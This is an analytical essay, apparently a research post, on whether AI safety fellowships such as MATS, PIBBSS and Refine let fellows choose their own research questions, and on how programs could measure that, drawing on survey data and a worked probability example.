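|---|---|---|
| GovAI research track | The fellow, after two weeks of exploration | Not stated; supervisor and staff advise |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | Not stated; OpenAI selects the fellows |
| Apart Research fellowship | The hackathon team, within the event's theme | Apart, after the hackathon and again after the Studio |
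| AI Safety Camp | The project lead | The organizers, before the lead recruits a team |

Apart and AI Safety Camp are also the two programs in the table that don't normally pay participants. Apart offers no stipend by default, though it helps fellows apply for grants. AI Safety Camp let leads apply for $1,500 in 2025, but had no money for stipends when it invited proposals for 2026. Both therefore set a minimum of only about ten hours a week, and Apart designed its program to fit around a full-time job. People can pursue almost any question this way if they can work on it in the evenings, usually without pay. Regardless of research taste, this tends to favor people with savings or an undemanding job.

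### Twenty researchers from other fields

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the program with the fullest public account of its results. Its summer fellowship brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and economics into AI safety, in the hope that their knowledge of brains, ecosystems or markets will help explain advanced AI.

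In 2022, PIBBSS chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants and matched them with 14 mentors for 12 weeks. Only four had encountered technical discussions of AI risk before. The organizers started them with a six-week reading group, then provided two retreats, weekly check-ins, talks, and varying amounts of individual research support.

The organizers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research. But they thought too little of this progress became "communicable research output" during the program, and considered this perhaps the main thing to improve. Fellows with little research experience tended to find the summer harder and would have benefited from more structure. PIBBSS didn't report how many such fellows there were or how their projects turned out.

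Six to ten is a wide range, and the people who estimated it wanted to run the program again. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organizers also had explanations for the low output besides poor planning. Some teams had submitted papers that weren't out yet, others wanted to develop their work further before publishing, and some projects were meant mainly to inform a mentor's own research.

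Another reason was that many fellows still had academic careers to think about. PIBBSS suspected that this led them to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker, and thought that such outside incentives could also influence their choice of topic. For example, a fellow who needs a publication in a neuroscience journal to get hired may choose a question that neuroscientists will like over one that matters more for AI safety, even if no mentor would have objected to the latter.

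Just over half of the projects were theoretical work on agency, complex systems and digital minds, and about half of those gained momentum. The questions resembled ones in the fellows' own disciplines, so fellows already shared much of the vocabulary. Work on current machine-learning systems was harder, and the projects that went well tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning. This suggests that fellows who choose freely might do better with topics near their own expertise, although such projects were also further from practical use.

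### How far did PIBBSS fellows choose?

PIBBSS hasn't reported how many topics came from fellows and how many from mentors, but most seem to have come from both. Before or during the 2022 program, the organizers grouped research directions into six clusters, based on conversations with mentors about their interests. They also let fellows and mentors decide together on the form and content of the output. In 2023, fellows and mentors were to work on "a collaborative research project".

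One mentor's account of that year shows how this could work. The mentor was generally excited about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow turned this interest into several project ideas, then chose one of the most promising and carried it out. He also supplied the method and did most to keep the project moving. At their meetings he mostly reported what he had found, and the mentor encouraged him and offered contacts.

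Some topics are so closely tied to a fellow's past that a mentor probably couldn't have assigned them. One 2023 fellow, who had studied the collective behavior of predatory army ants, looked for capabilities that might emerge in groups of AI models but not in a single one. A mentor could have suggested studying groups of models, but probably not the connection to ants.

A few fellows in 2023 had no mentor and pursued their own research. There were probably three to five of them, since the program had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, some of whom took two fellows. Nora and Dusan, who ran that year's program, say they allowed this only when they were excited about the research direction and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They thought the arrangement had "essentially worked well" and could help with the shortage of mentors, but they don't compare these fellows' results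 with anyone else's.

These few fellows clearly set their own direction, though they still needed the organizers' approval. The rest didn't necessarily have the final say, but they had substantial influence, probably more than most fellows in a MATS stream that assigns projects.

### More structure and more experience

PIBBSS made several changes in 2023. Fellows now submitted reports at the start, middle and end, covering their research goal, plan, theory of change, progress, and a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that the project had failed and worked out why. They worked remotely for the first half and then spent six weeks together in Prague. The program ended with a public symposium with about 170 visitors.

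The first report comes early enough to avoid the main weakness of MATS's midpoint plan. Nora and Dusan were much more excited about the research output than they had been in 2022, and they gave the reports some of the credit. But the 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average than the 2022 fellows. PIBBSS had decided after the first summer to accept fewer people without graduate-level experience. Since it made this change at the same time as it added structure, nobody can tell which helped more.

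In 2024 PIBBSS moved the whole three-month fellowship to London, hired a program director, and again took more senior people, including an assistant professor of mathematics. The organizers reported more publication-ready work and more projects involving current AI systems. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. One mentor placed a fellow's interpretability paper at the 70th percentile for that field, which is good for a newcomer.

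PIBBSS still wanted more technical help for experimental projects, better support after the fellowship, and a better balance between technical and theoretical work in the next cohort. It planned to run the program again in 2025 with more research support, and its report on 2024 invited applications. These plans don't show whether the fellowship is still running in late 2026.

### Refine's zero out of five

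Refine had a more ambitious goal, which was to help people develop radically different agendas for alignment instead of joining established ones. Conjecture, an AI company in London, started it as an incubator in 2022. The program focused more on conceptual research (working out what the problem is and what a solution would need to do) than on running experiments on existing models.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), organizer Adam Shimi scored the program's results as zero out of five. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. Of the others, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

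The participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. Several established researchers told Shimi that participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. All five participants said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

Shimi blamed the result on a lack of focus at every stage. He had advertised mainly in online communities where AI safety was already popular, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment immediately, could cope with the emotional and financial strain of working alone, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants were strong on these traits, but each had at least one to work on. He also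 wished he had started with exercises on theories of change, an overview of current research, and a determined search for flaws in people's models of the problem.

Refine's organizers pushed participants to generate and revise ideas, and put less emphasis on making them legible to others until the last part of the program. PIBBSS had not planned to de-emphasize legibility, but it had trouble with legible output that same summer. Asking for clear writing too early may lead people to drop a strange idea because they can't explain it yet. But other researchers can't point out that an idea is old or wrong until they understand it.

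The fact that none of the five participants founded a radically new agenda is weak evidence that the approach can't work. If each participant in a well-run program had a one-in-five chance of founding one, which seems generous, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time. By the less demanding standard of directing their own research, two of the five succeeded and another was trying to. That is a decent result for a program about ownership, though Shimi doesn't report how many of them would have done the same without Refine.

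Shimi didn't plan a second cohort. Doing it properly would have taken more effort, MATS was already training conceptual researchers and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and he considered his own team's research more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal of training other people to find new directions, arguing that it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. His argument makes most sense for someone who already has a promising answer to pursue, as he thought he did.

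### Tracks for people with an agenda

Its first summer led PIBBSS to consider a longer program for people who could already do its kind of research independently, with support tailored to their own research directions. In January 2024 it started hosting several full-time research affiliates, some of them former fellows. Other organizations have created similar positions, but what they provide varies widely.

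| Track | Length | Entry bar | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS affiliates | First proposed as six months or more | Able to pursue this kind of research independently | Tailored support; supervisor not specified |
| Constellation's Visiting Fellowship | 3–6 months | Working full time on AI safety, ideally with funding | None provided |
| Independent route in Astra's strategy stream | About 5 months | Several years of full-time work in the field | Constellation staff, no mentor |
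| MATS Residency, Anchor track | 1–2 years | Research plan, two references, evidence of owning an open-ended problem | No day-to-day supervision; review every 12 weeks |

Constellation offers the least direction. Its *Visiting Fellowship* has no mandatory activities and pays no stipend, but covers travel, housing, meals and an office in Berkeley. Constellation expects fellows to come in at least three days a week on average and lets them stay for up to six months in any two-year period. In an earlier call for applications, it said that the fellowship was not a mentorship program and that ideal candidates would either already have a mentor or be experienced enough to direct most of their own work.

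If the mentor or employer back home decides what a visiting fellow works on, the fellow may therefore have no more ownership than Ruth did. Constellation doesn't change who controls the research. It mainly gives people a place to discuss it, where they may learn, for example, that another team tried the same thing last year.

Most fellows in Astra's 2026–27 strategy stream will work on topics related to their mentor's priorities, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. Constellation expects only "a small number" to pursue independent research, on topics it considers exceptionally important, and sets a high bar for them. It is especially interested in broad strategy for AI safety, preventing extreme concentrations of power, and getting governments or AI companies to adopt strategies.

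In a separate post about the stream, Constellation says it considers professionals for the independent route if they have several years of full-time work in AI safety and want to address a neglected problem. Its own staff support these fellows instead of a mentor. Constellation also recruits people with less than about a year in the field, and people from policy, law or industry, but doesn't mention this route for them. It can refuse a topic at the application stage if it decides the topic isn't important enough. It doesn't describe what would happen if an independent fellow wanted to switch halfway through to a topic it favored less.

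The Anchor track, one of three in the MATS Residency, is the longest and best paid of these. MATS announced it as a two-year staff-researcher role for people who want to develop an independent agenda without doing a PhD or postdoc, though its website gives the length as one to two years. MATS pays residents $155,000 to $285,000 a year, depending on location, seniority and experience, and sets no fixed limit on computing. It plans to take up to 30 residents a year across all three tracks.

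According to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, Anchor applicants must submit a short research plan with a theory of change, a work sample, and references from two people who have directly supervised or evaluated their work. They must also describe their strongest evidence that they can take ownership of an open-ended problem and make progress on it. They don't need publications or previous AI safety experience, although MATS says elsewhere that strong applicants will know the field well. MATS lists three areas it is most excited about, including oversight of AI systems that do alignment research, but invites applicants to propose whatever they believe matters most.

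Anchor residents first develop their plan with help from staff and outside advisors, and then have wide latitude. From the second 12-week block, they also check in with a peer every two weeks. Day to day, the advisors are "a resource, not a line of oversight", as MATS puts it, because residents decide when to show their work to anyone. But according to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, the advisors also join MATS staff on a panel that reviews each resident's evidence at the end of every block, and can recommend whether support should continue.

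A resident would face about eight of these reviews in two years. After 12 months, residents who are making strong progress also enter an "Independence Pathway Review", which provides feedback to guide their second year. Nobody assigns residents a new question, but a panel that dislikes a resident's question could recommend that MATS stop funding it. This matters more if the panel goes by its own enthusiasm for the topic rather than the quality of the work. Encouragingly, MATS says it wants residents to take risks and that not every project will reach its original goal. It is unclear whether a panel would apply this to a resident whose first three blocks produced only dead ends.

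Nobody has tested any of this yet. MATS closed applications for the first intake on October 31, 2026, scheduled interviews and work tests for early December, and expects the first residents to start in early 2027.

### Do these tracks build independence or select for it?

The four programs seem mostly to select for ownership. Each looks for people who can already direct research, and the Anchor track's entry requirements come close to a definition of ownership. If most Anchor residents are running their own agendas in 2029, that will be a good outcome, but many of them might have done so anyway with a grant.

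Judging by how it divides its strategy applicants, Constellation also seems to expect people to become independent by working with someone first, and to reserve full freedom for those who have already done so. It reports that the organizations it hosts want people with strong strategic thinking and initiative, and that even candidates from established AI safety programs often fall short of the level full-time jobs require. (Constellation was advertising a program meant to fix this, so it had a reason to stress the problem.) It gives those candidates mentors, feedback from senior strategists and practice at explaining how their work would have an effect, rather than the independent route.

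Constellation can point to some successes with supervised fellows in its Astra fellowship. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began the scenario that became *AI 2027* while working with Daniel Kokotajlo in Astra's first cohort, and the three later worked together at the AI Futures Project. Another Astra fellow, Joe Kwon, wrote a research agenda on AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and said that feedback from clear conceptual thinkers had made this easier. The fellows had a lot of help in both cases, and Constellation presumably picked its best examples.

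Selecting for independence can still be worthwhile. Someone who would run an excellent research program may lack the time because they spend the week on an employer's projects. Two years of salary could greatly improve what that person produces, even if their judgment stayed the same. People may also get better at directing research by doing it for longer than a summer. An Anchor resident could pursue a question, see it fail, choose another, and learn from comparing them, which is nearly impossible in 12 weeks.

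MATS will be in a good position to find out. It already asks every Residency applicant what they would do without a place. Two years later, it could ask the applicants it narrowly rejected what they are working on and who chose the topic, then compare their answers with the residents'. Because there are at most 30 residents a year, spread over three tracks, it would take several intakes to detect anything but a very large effect.

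Selecting fellows for independence does disadvantage people who haven't yet had the chance to show it. If Ruth applied for the Anchor track straight after her summer at MATS, her evidence would be a project whose question her mentor chose, and he would be an obvious person to ask for a reference. He could praise her code, her experiments and her persistence, but he couldn't say much about how well she chooses problems. She could get better evidence by leading a team at AI Safety Camp or taking an idea through Apart's hackathons, if she had another way to pay her rent.

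## Do fellows set their own agendas afterwards?

Some fellows clearly set their own agendas afterwards, since a few alumni now run organizations built around a research question they care about. Nobody seems to know how many fellows do this. Refine reported that two of its five participants were pursuing their own ideas when it ended, but no larger program appears to have published a similar count. Programs have mostly collected fellows' and mentors' ratings of research skills and counted alumni's jobs and papers.

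### Rating research taste

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows at the start and end of the program to rate how well they could "independently iterate on research direction" on a ten-point scale, where an 8 meant that a person could typically find fruitful directions alone. The average rating rose by 1.35 points.

MATS's write-up gives the average gain but not the average starting point, so it doesn't show how many fellows reached an 8. If Ruth had started at 5 and gained the average amount, she would have finished at 6.35. That would be real progress for ten weeks, but by the scale's definitions she still couldn't reliably find a good direction by herself.

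Fellows also rated three other abilities before and after. Theory of change rose by 1.25 points, technical skill by 1.53 and knowledge of the field by 1.93, so the two ratings closest to agenda-setting rose the least. The scales are defined differently, and a point may be harder to gain on one than on another. Still, one would expect roughly this order because feedback on research directions is slow.

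Self-ratings can understate or overstate improvement. Fellows couldn't see their first answers when they gave their second, and some rated their skill or knowledge lower at the end. MATS suggested that they may have answered inconsistently or discovered how much they didn't know. A fellow who improves but also judges themselves more harshly can give the same rating both times. Fellows may also overrate their progress because they have just spent ten weeks on the program and want to think it worked.

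The previous summer, MATS had instead asked fellows, only at the end of the program, to rate how much it had improved their ability to steer research, from 1 for no change to 10 for a significant increase. The average was 6.9. This can't be compared with the winter's 1.35 to show that the program got worse, because the summer number is a direct rating of improvement and the winter number is the difference between two ratings of ability. A fellow who went from 5 to 6.35 could honestly have answered 7 to the summer question.

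| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering research, rated by fellows | 6.9/10 for improvement | Ability up 1.35 points |
| Theory of change, rated by fellows | 5.9/10 for improvement | Ability up 1.25 points |
| Research taste, rated by mentors | 7.1/10 | 7.2/10 |
| Taste rating that means a fellow can typically find fruitful directions alone | 7 | 8 |

One summer fellow explained that they had mostly gained confidence. They used to assume that other researchers had already asked every question worth asking about a paper, or dismissed it as uninteresting. This confidence could matter a lot for setting an agenda, since people are unlikely to propose a question if they believe the good ones are all gone. Another credited the other fellows, who spent all day telling one another which approaches would fail and what to read.

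### What mentors thought

Mentors know more than fellows about what good taste looks like, but their winter ratings can't show whether fellows' taste improved. They rated it at 7.2 on average halfway through the program but hadn't rated it at the start.

It is also hard to tell what a 7.2 means. In the summer, MATS told mentors that a 7 described someone who could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and the average was 7.1. In the winter, MATS used that description for an 8, assuming mentors used the same scale as fellows, yet the average barely moved. I think the simpler explanation is that many mentors give a 7 to someone they consider good, regardless of the definition, though the winter fellows may have been better.

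One mentor wrote in an online discussion that they had given plenty of 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified.

MATS later changed what it asked mentors to rate. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors of its sixth to ninth cohorts rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but not on taste. Among the 76 to 106 fellows analysed per cohort, a single factor, roughly the mentor's overall opinion of the fellow, accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings, compared with about 25% if the ratings were unrelated. A fifth rating for taste might therefore add little information beyond that overall opinion.

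Ruth's mentor would have found it awkward to rate her taste anyway, because in week five she told him that his question was the wrong one. He might have given her an 8 if he privately agreed, but otherwise her objection would have looked like poor judgment.

### Crediting the mentor less

In summer 2023, fellows who credited their mentors less tended to improve more at theories of change, even after MATS controlled for how highly fellows rated their mentors. This could seem to favor hands-off mentoring. Perhaps fellows learn to think about the purpose of their research when nobody does it for them.

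The finding doesn't show this, partly because it measures mentors' contribution as a share of the program's total value. Suppose two fellows get equally good help from their mentors, and one also attends an excellent workshop on theories of change. She improves more, and she attributes a smaller share of the program's value to her mentor because the total is larger, not because her mentor helped less.

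The fellows probably also started at different levels. MATS found that those who credited their mentors with more of the value were more likely to say they would otherwise have spent the summer working at an alignment organization. People with that option had presumably already thought about how research reduces AI risk, so they had less room to improve.

The share of the value that fellows credit to a mentor is a poor measure of the mentor's control. One fellow who put the share above 90% described talking through their research with the mentor, who noticed slight misconceptions. A mentor can do that without making any decisions about the research. MATS had also asked the same cohort how much creative control they had over their research direction. Comparing those answers with the reported improvement would have been a more direct test, though it still wouldn't have proved cause.

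### Between 13% and 67%

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Among respondents, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29% (about 21 people) were doing alignment research independently.

The 85 or so alumni who didn't answer the survey could change the result considerably. If none of them did independent alignment research, the true share was 21 out of 157, or about 13%. If all of them did, it was about 67%. Neither extreme is plausible, but it isn't clear whether the 29% is too high or too low. Alumni who had left the field had little reason to fill in a survey about it. Those with demanding jobs at AI companies may not have had time, while independent researchers might have wanted to stay in touch with an organization that could introduce them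 to collaborators.

Even an exact figure for independent researchers would not measure how many people set their own agendas. "Independent" means roughly that no employer directs the person's research, and some people may work this way only until they find a job on someone else's agenda. During the MATS extension, for example, several fellows did independent research while looking for a permanent job.

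Two respondents' career plans show how poorly the category fits. One had about ten project ideas to pursue independently and meant to start with the quick, tractable ones, especially those that connected with other people's work. They were choosing their own questions, though the description doesn't explain how one project would lead to the next. The other wanted to work out how to break neural networks into parts so that interpretability research could start properly. That would support research on the foundations of agency, which would in turn support alignment. This plan connects its questions and gives reasons for their order, so it amounts to an agenda whether or not it is right. But this respondent was building a team at an organization, and may well have counted as employed.

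Some of the 21 would also have done independent research without MATS. Half of the summer 2023 fellows said they might have spent that summer doing independent research if they hadn't been in the program, though they could choose more than one answer. In winter 2023–24, 24% listed independent alignment research without a mentor as an alternative.

A high share of alumni working independently is not necessarily good news either. One alumnus told MATS that being an independent researcher was "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. If such people got jobs where they could choose their questions, the share would fall even though more alumni were setting agendas.

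### Jobs, papers and start-ups

MATS has published newer figures, but they are less informative about independence than the 2024 survey because they don't separate independent researchers from employees. In its 2025 call for applicants, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. It gave the same percentages for the same group when it advertised its autumn 2026 program, possibly from the same count, and about the same figures for alumni in general when it advertised its summer 2026 program.

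MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents from its first to eighth cohorts. The published results cover employers, funding, publications and how the program had helped, but not who chose what alumni were working on. The most common help was better research or technical skill, which 32 respondents named, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). "Research or technical skill" could mean choosing better experiments or just writing faster code.

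There are reasons to be cautious about this survey. MATS warns that its respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. MATS also says in its commentary that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but the counts contradict this. The table shows 94% of respondents from the most recent group at AI safety organizations and 100% at leading AI companies. Those categories could overlap, but the commentary puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50–80% or more across cohorts, so the table may contain an error.

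Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows in its own program went on to join the company full time to work on AI safety. This is an impressive result for a program that trains people in Anthropic's research areas, but it doesn't show who chose the fellows' questions, either during the program, when mentors pitched the projects, or afterwards. A new employee might continue the mentor's project, take an assignment from another team, or persuade colleagues to open a new line of research. The percentage counts all three equally, and a fellow who turned down a job at Anthropic to pursue their own agenda would lower it.

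Publications have the same problem. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship, and 68% of respondents to the 2024 MATS survey had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Ruth could also publish her study as first author, even though she tried to abandon its question. Publication rates also partly reflect who a program admits. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that reviewers' assessments of applicants' publication records consistently predicted whether they published afterwards.

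Founding an organization comes closer to setting an agenda, because somebody has to decide what it will do. Several respondents to the 2024 survey mentioned starting research organizations to pursue a particular agenda, and one said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, wouldn't exist without MATS. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 9 of the 56 fellows they evaluated could found a new safety research organization within a year if they wanted to. MATS hasn't reported how many of the nine tried.

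The 10% of fellows who co-founded start-ups are only a rough guide to how many set their own agendas. Some founders may run operations or sell a product while a colleague sets the research direction. The figure also leaves out fellows who direct a line of research at an organization they didn't found, which may be the more common way to set an agenda, since most jobs in the field are at existing organizations.

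### What to measure instead

A program that wanted to know whether its alumni set agendas could ask who originated the question each of them is working on, how far it is from their mentor's topics, and whether they are still pursuing the same line of research after a year. No single answer is enough. Here are three ways Ruth's next year might go:

| Ruth a year later | Has a safety job | Originated the question | Far from her mentor's topics | Same line of research after a year |
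|---|---|---|---|---|
| She joins her mentor's team and extends his series on monitors | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| She joins a company's interpretability team, which assigns her several unrelated projects | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| She gets a small grant to study whether models reason differently when they have information that something is reading their reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the third Ruth is directing her own research, but she is also the only one a placement figure might count as a failure. She would also score poorly on a measure based only on how much her research topic differs from her mentor's, since both study monitoring.

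Who came up with a question is the most useful of these measures and the hardest to establish. Ideas often come out of conversations, and a year later the fellow and the mentor may each remember having the idea first. A program could reduce this problem by asking them separately, in the week they settle on a project, who proposed the question and what each would have chosen alone. At the one-year follow-up, it could ask alumni what their next two studies will be, why those two, and who could stop the work. Alumni who have their own agenda should be able to answer the first two questions easily.

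For distance, a program could give outside researchers a summary of an alumnus's current work, along with summaries of three mentors' research, and ask them to guess which mentor supervised the alumnus. If they guessed right about a third of the time, alumni would have moved well away from their mentors. If they guessed right nine times out of ten, most alumni would still be working nearby. That might be for good reasons, because a fellow can examine a mentor's agenda, find it convincing and stay. (The judges would also have to avoid recognizing the papers, which is difficult in a small field.)

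It takes time to see whether fellows persist with an agenda. MATS staff commented after the summer 2023 program that a fellow's research and career are difficult to evaluate until roughly 3 to 12 months later. The later end of that range seems better for judging agendas, because a fellow may need six months just to finish the first project, and the second project shows whether there was a plan. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had taken an idea developed at MATS back to Imperial College and was trying to turn it into a PhD project. This looks like a good sign about both where the agenda came from and whether it lasted, even though a placement table would list the person only as a student. A program should also count it as a success when alumni abandon a line of research for a good reason.

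MATS already has one measure of research taste that doesn't rely on self-assessment. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants to the summer 2026 program who evaluated a hypothetical research direction. At least one stream ranked 26 of the 55 applicants who exceeded expectations on the test, compared with 6 of the 50 who fell below them. MATS used the test for selection, but it could give fellows a similar test with a different scenario at the end of the program to see whether they improved.

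The test would need some changes first. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and on average they scored almost the same as the group that exceeded expectations, so fellows would have to take the test under supervision. It also measures how well people judge a direction that someone else supplied, so a fellow could become very good at it without ever having a promising idea.

### Compared with whom?

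Even if MATS did all this and found that 30% of fellows were setting their own agendas a year later, it wouldn't know how many would have done so without the program. It selects for research taste, and many of its fellows had already planned to do research. Fellows' self-ratings have the same problem, because people who spend ten weeks on research anywhere probably get somewhat better at directing it.

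As with the Residency, the obvious comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place. In a forum comment, Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15% and described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put roughly 63 others on a waiting list. Some of them may have received a place later, but the rest would make a fairly good comparison group.

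Suppose everyone answered the survey, and 30% of the 120 fellows and 15% of the 63 people turned away were setting their own agendas after a year. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 40. At the 2024 survey's 46% response rate, the same percentages would come from about 55 fellows and 29 others, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in eight. A program with 120 fellows is therefore big enough to detect a doubling, but only if it keeps in touch with the people it turned away.

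The groups wouldn't be identical, because streams ranked the successful applicants higher, so part of any gap would reflect selection rather than the program's effect. Finding no gap would be more informative, since it would mean that fellows started with an advantage, received three months of mentoring, and still were no more likely to direct their own research.

Kidd also thinks an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one. Outsiders would have less reason to want a particular answer, and alumni might be more candid with them about whether a mentor really chose their research question, since they may still need that mentor's reference.

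## When does early choice help a fellow, and when does it hurt?

Early choice probably helps fellows who can discover a bad choice early enough to choose again. It probably hurts those who can't, who often include newcomers in a ten-week program. Programs don't seem to have published any comparison between fellows who chose their own questions and similar fellows who didn't, so the evidence consists of arguments, fellows' comments, and studies of people who trained as scientists in other ways.

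### Why a mentor might choose better

A newcomer who has read a few dozen papers can't easily tell whether a question matters, whether somebody has already answered it, or how long it would take, but a mentor often can. One fellow in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort found their mentor's advice on research directions consistently good and wrote, "I would have done waaaaay less valuable research on my own." A fellow from the previous summer thought they had become more realistic about agendas, after perhaps starting with ones that were too grand. PIBBSS's less experienced fellows, who had a lot of say over their topics, tended to find their summer harder.

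Both MATS fellows may well be right, but neither ran the project they would have chosen alone. They had also learned what counts as valuable research partly from the mentor whose ideas they were judging. If newcomers judge their own ideas poorly, they probably don't judge their mentor's very well either.

Mentors misjudge projects too. When MATS surveyed its winter mentors, many fewer said mentoring had advanced their own agenda than had hoped it would. MATS thought this was mainly because first-time mentors had expected more than anyone could do in ten weeks, and 16 of the 23 mentors were new to the program. Mentors probably know better than newcomers which questions matter, but someone who has never supervised a ten-week project may not know much better than the fellow what will fit into one.

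### Ten weeks and two hours

In a short program, a bad choice uses up much of the time, and how much depends on how soon the fellow notices. Suppose a good project takes six weeks, and half of a mentor's ideas are good but only a quarter of a beginner's are. A fellow who takes one of the mentor's ideas and isn't allowed to drop it has a 50% chance of finishing something good.

| Who supplies the ideas | Fellow can't switch | Can switch, bad ideas show after three weeks | Can switch, bad ideas show after one week |
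|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Beginner | 25% | 44% | 76% |

A beginner who can recognize a bad idea within a week has time to start five projects and still finish the last one. That gives them better odds of success than a fellow who is stuck with a single idea from an expert. If recognizing a bad idea takes three weeks, the beginner can try only two projects, and the fellow with the expert's idea has better odds.

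These numbers are made up, and real tests are less reliable. But the example illustrates why a short program has good reason to start fellows on a mentor's ideas without making them stay with those ideas.

Mentors' time is also scarce. Winter fellows estimated that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the program. When MATS asked mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, 95% said progress on their own projects. A mentor who doesn't know a fellow's topic well has to spend some of those 20 hours reading about it, which leaves less time to point out dead ends.

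This seems like the best argument for limiting what fellows choose, but it applies more to the choice of research area than to the choice of question. A fellow who comes up with a question the mentor never thought of can get just as much out of their meetings if the mentor has worked in that field for years.

### Freedom without attention

Several winter fellows who had a lot of freedom wanted more from their mentors. MATS grouped fellows' comments by how much of the program's value they credited to mentorship, and the lowest group included the fellow who enjoyed the intellectual freedom of having a mentor with only a high-level view of the project. This fellow thought the mentor was brilliant apart from her lack of involvement, and got enough guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations with the rest of the cohort. A remote fellow worked largely without the mentor,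 apart from weekly meetings of 20 to 30 minutes near the end, mostly to report on progress.

Another fellow considered mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. Their mentor answered questions very quickly and helped set an ambitious agenda while "constantly empowering the team to drive it forward".

The dissatisfied fellows were asking for more attention, not less choice. A mentor who lets a fellow choose the question can still read drafts and argue about the experimental design, while one who assigns the question can then give no further help. Anyone who compares "free" fellows with "directed" ones is therefore partly comparing neglected fellows with supervised ones, and could easily blame freedom for harm caused by neglect.

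The comments can't show how common any of these experiences were. MATS calls them representative, but it printed only a few from each group.

### Did fewer pivots help fellows publish?

Fellows who keep looking for a better question may end up more worried about their publication record, judging by MATS's surveys. In summer 2023, more fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle at the end of the program (75%) than at the start. The next winter, fewer named it at the end than at the start, though more than 60% still did. MATS took this to suggest that winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly" or doing work they couldn't publish. Staff had formed the same impression from watching them.

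The inference is weak because MATS published no count of pivots for either cohort, and fellows reported what they felt stood in their way, not what they had published. MATS suggested that obstacles may have grown in the summer because fellows discovered ones they had underestimated. The two cohorts also had different fellows and mostly different mentors. The winter program lasted ten weeks and the summer program eight, so winter fellows had more time to make a project publishable.

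Even if MATS is right, fellows can pivot less and still choose their own research questions. Someone who picks a question in the first week and sticks to it never pivots. A fellow can also pivot twice without choosing to, if their mentor reassigns them. And fellows can produce publishable work by finishing something dull, as Ruth might.

The summer survey contains another hint in favor of mentors. Fellows who saw their publication record as an obstacle at the start but not at the end credited more of the program's value to their mentor, even after MATS controlled for how highly they rated that mentor. Perhaps these mentors chose questions that led to papers. But mentors also edit drafts and know what reviewers want, and fellows may give their mentors more credit because they are grateful for a new paper.

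### Practice at choosing

The main argument for early choice is that judging research questions well takes practice. One winter mentor thought becoming a good researcher was to some extent "about putting in a bunch of hours", even if some of those hours went into projects that failed.

But people only learn from a failure if they can tell what caused it. When a beginner's experiment shows nothing, the question may have been bad, or the beginner may have tested a good question badly. An experienced researcher can often tell which, but a beginner usually can't, and may draw the wrong lesson and abandon a promising line of work. This is a reason for fellows to learn the methods first, on a question someone else vouches for, and choose their own question afterwards.

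A fellow who postpones choosing a research problem may never choose one. They might execute a mentor's project well, get an endorsement for it, spend the extension finishing the paper, and then take a job on someone else's agenda because the paper showed how well they execute. Nobody has treated the fellow badly, but after two years they still haven't chosen a question. Postponing the choice is therefore a good plan only if the program, the mentor or the fellow has decided when it will happen.

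### Copying the field's priorities

People also worry that fellows who only carry out other people's ideas will absorb the field's current priorities without questioning them. MATS raised a similar worry when it explained how it selected mentors for winter 2023–24, writing that supporting too many people with one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field. At the time, it had about 60 fellows per cohort and estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers. That winter, 52% of fellows' final talks featured interpretability. MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, was overrepresented, and planned to shift toward evaluations, control and oversight.

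It is less clear that free choice would have spread fellows across more topics. MATS said that would-be fellows, as well as mentors, were strongly interested in mechanistic interpretability. Newcomers read the same popular papers, and many arrive wanting to work on the same topic. If a program wants variety, choosing different mentors may well work better than letting fellows choose their questions. Free choice probably helps most when fellows know something their mentors don't, like the PIBBSS fellow who had studied army ants.

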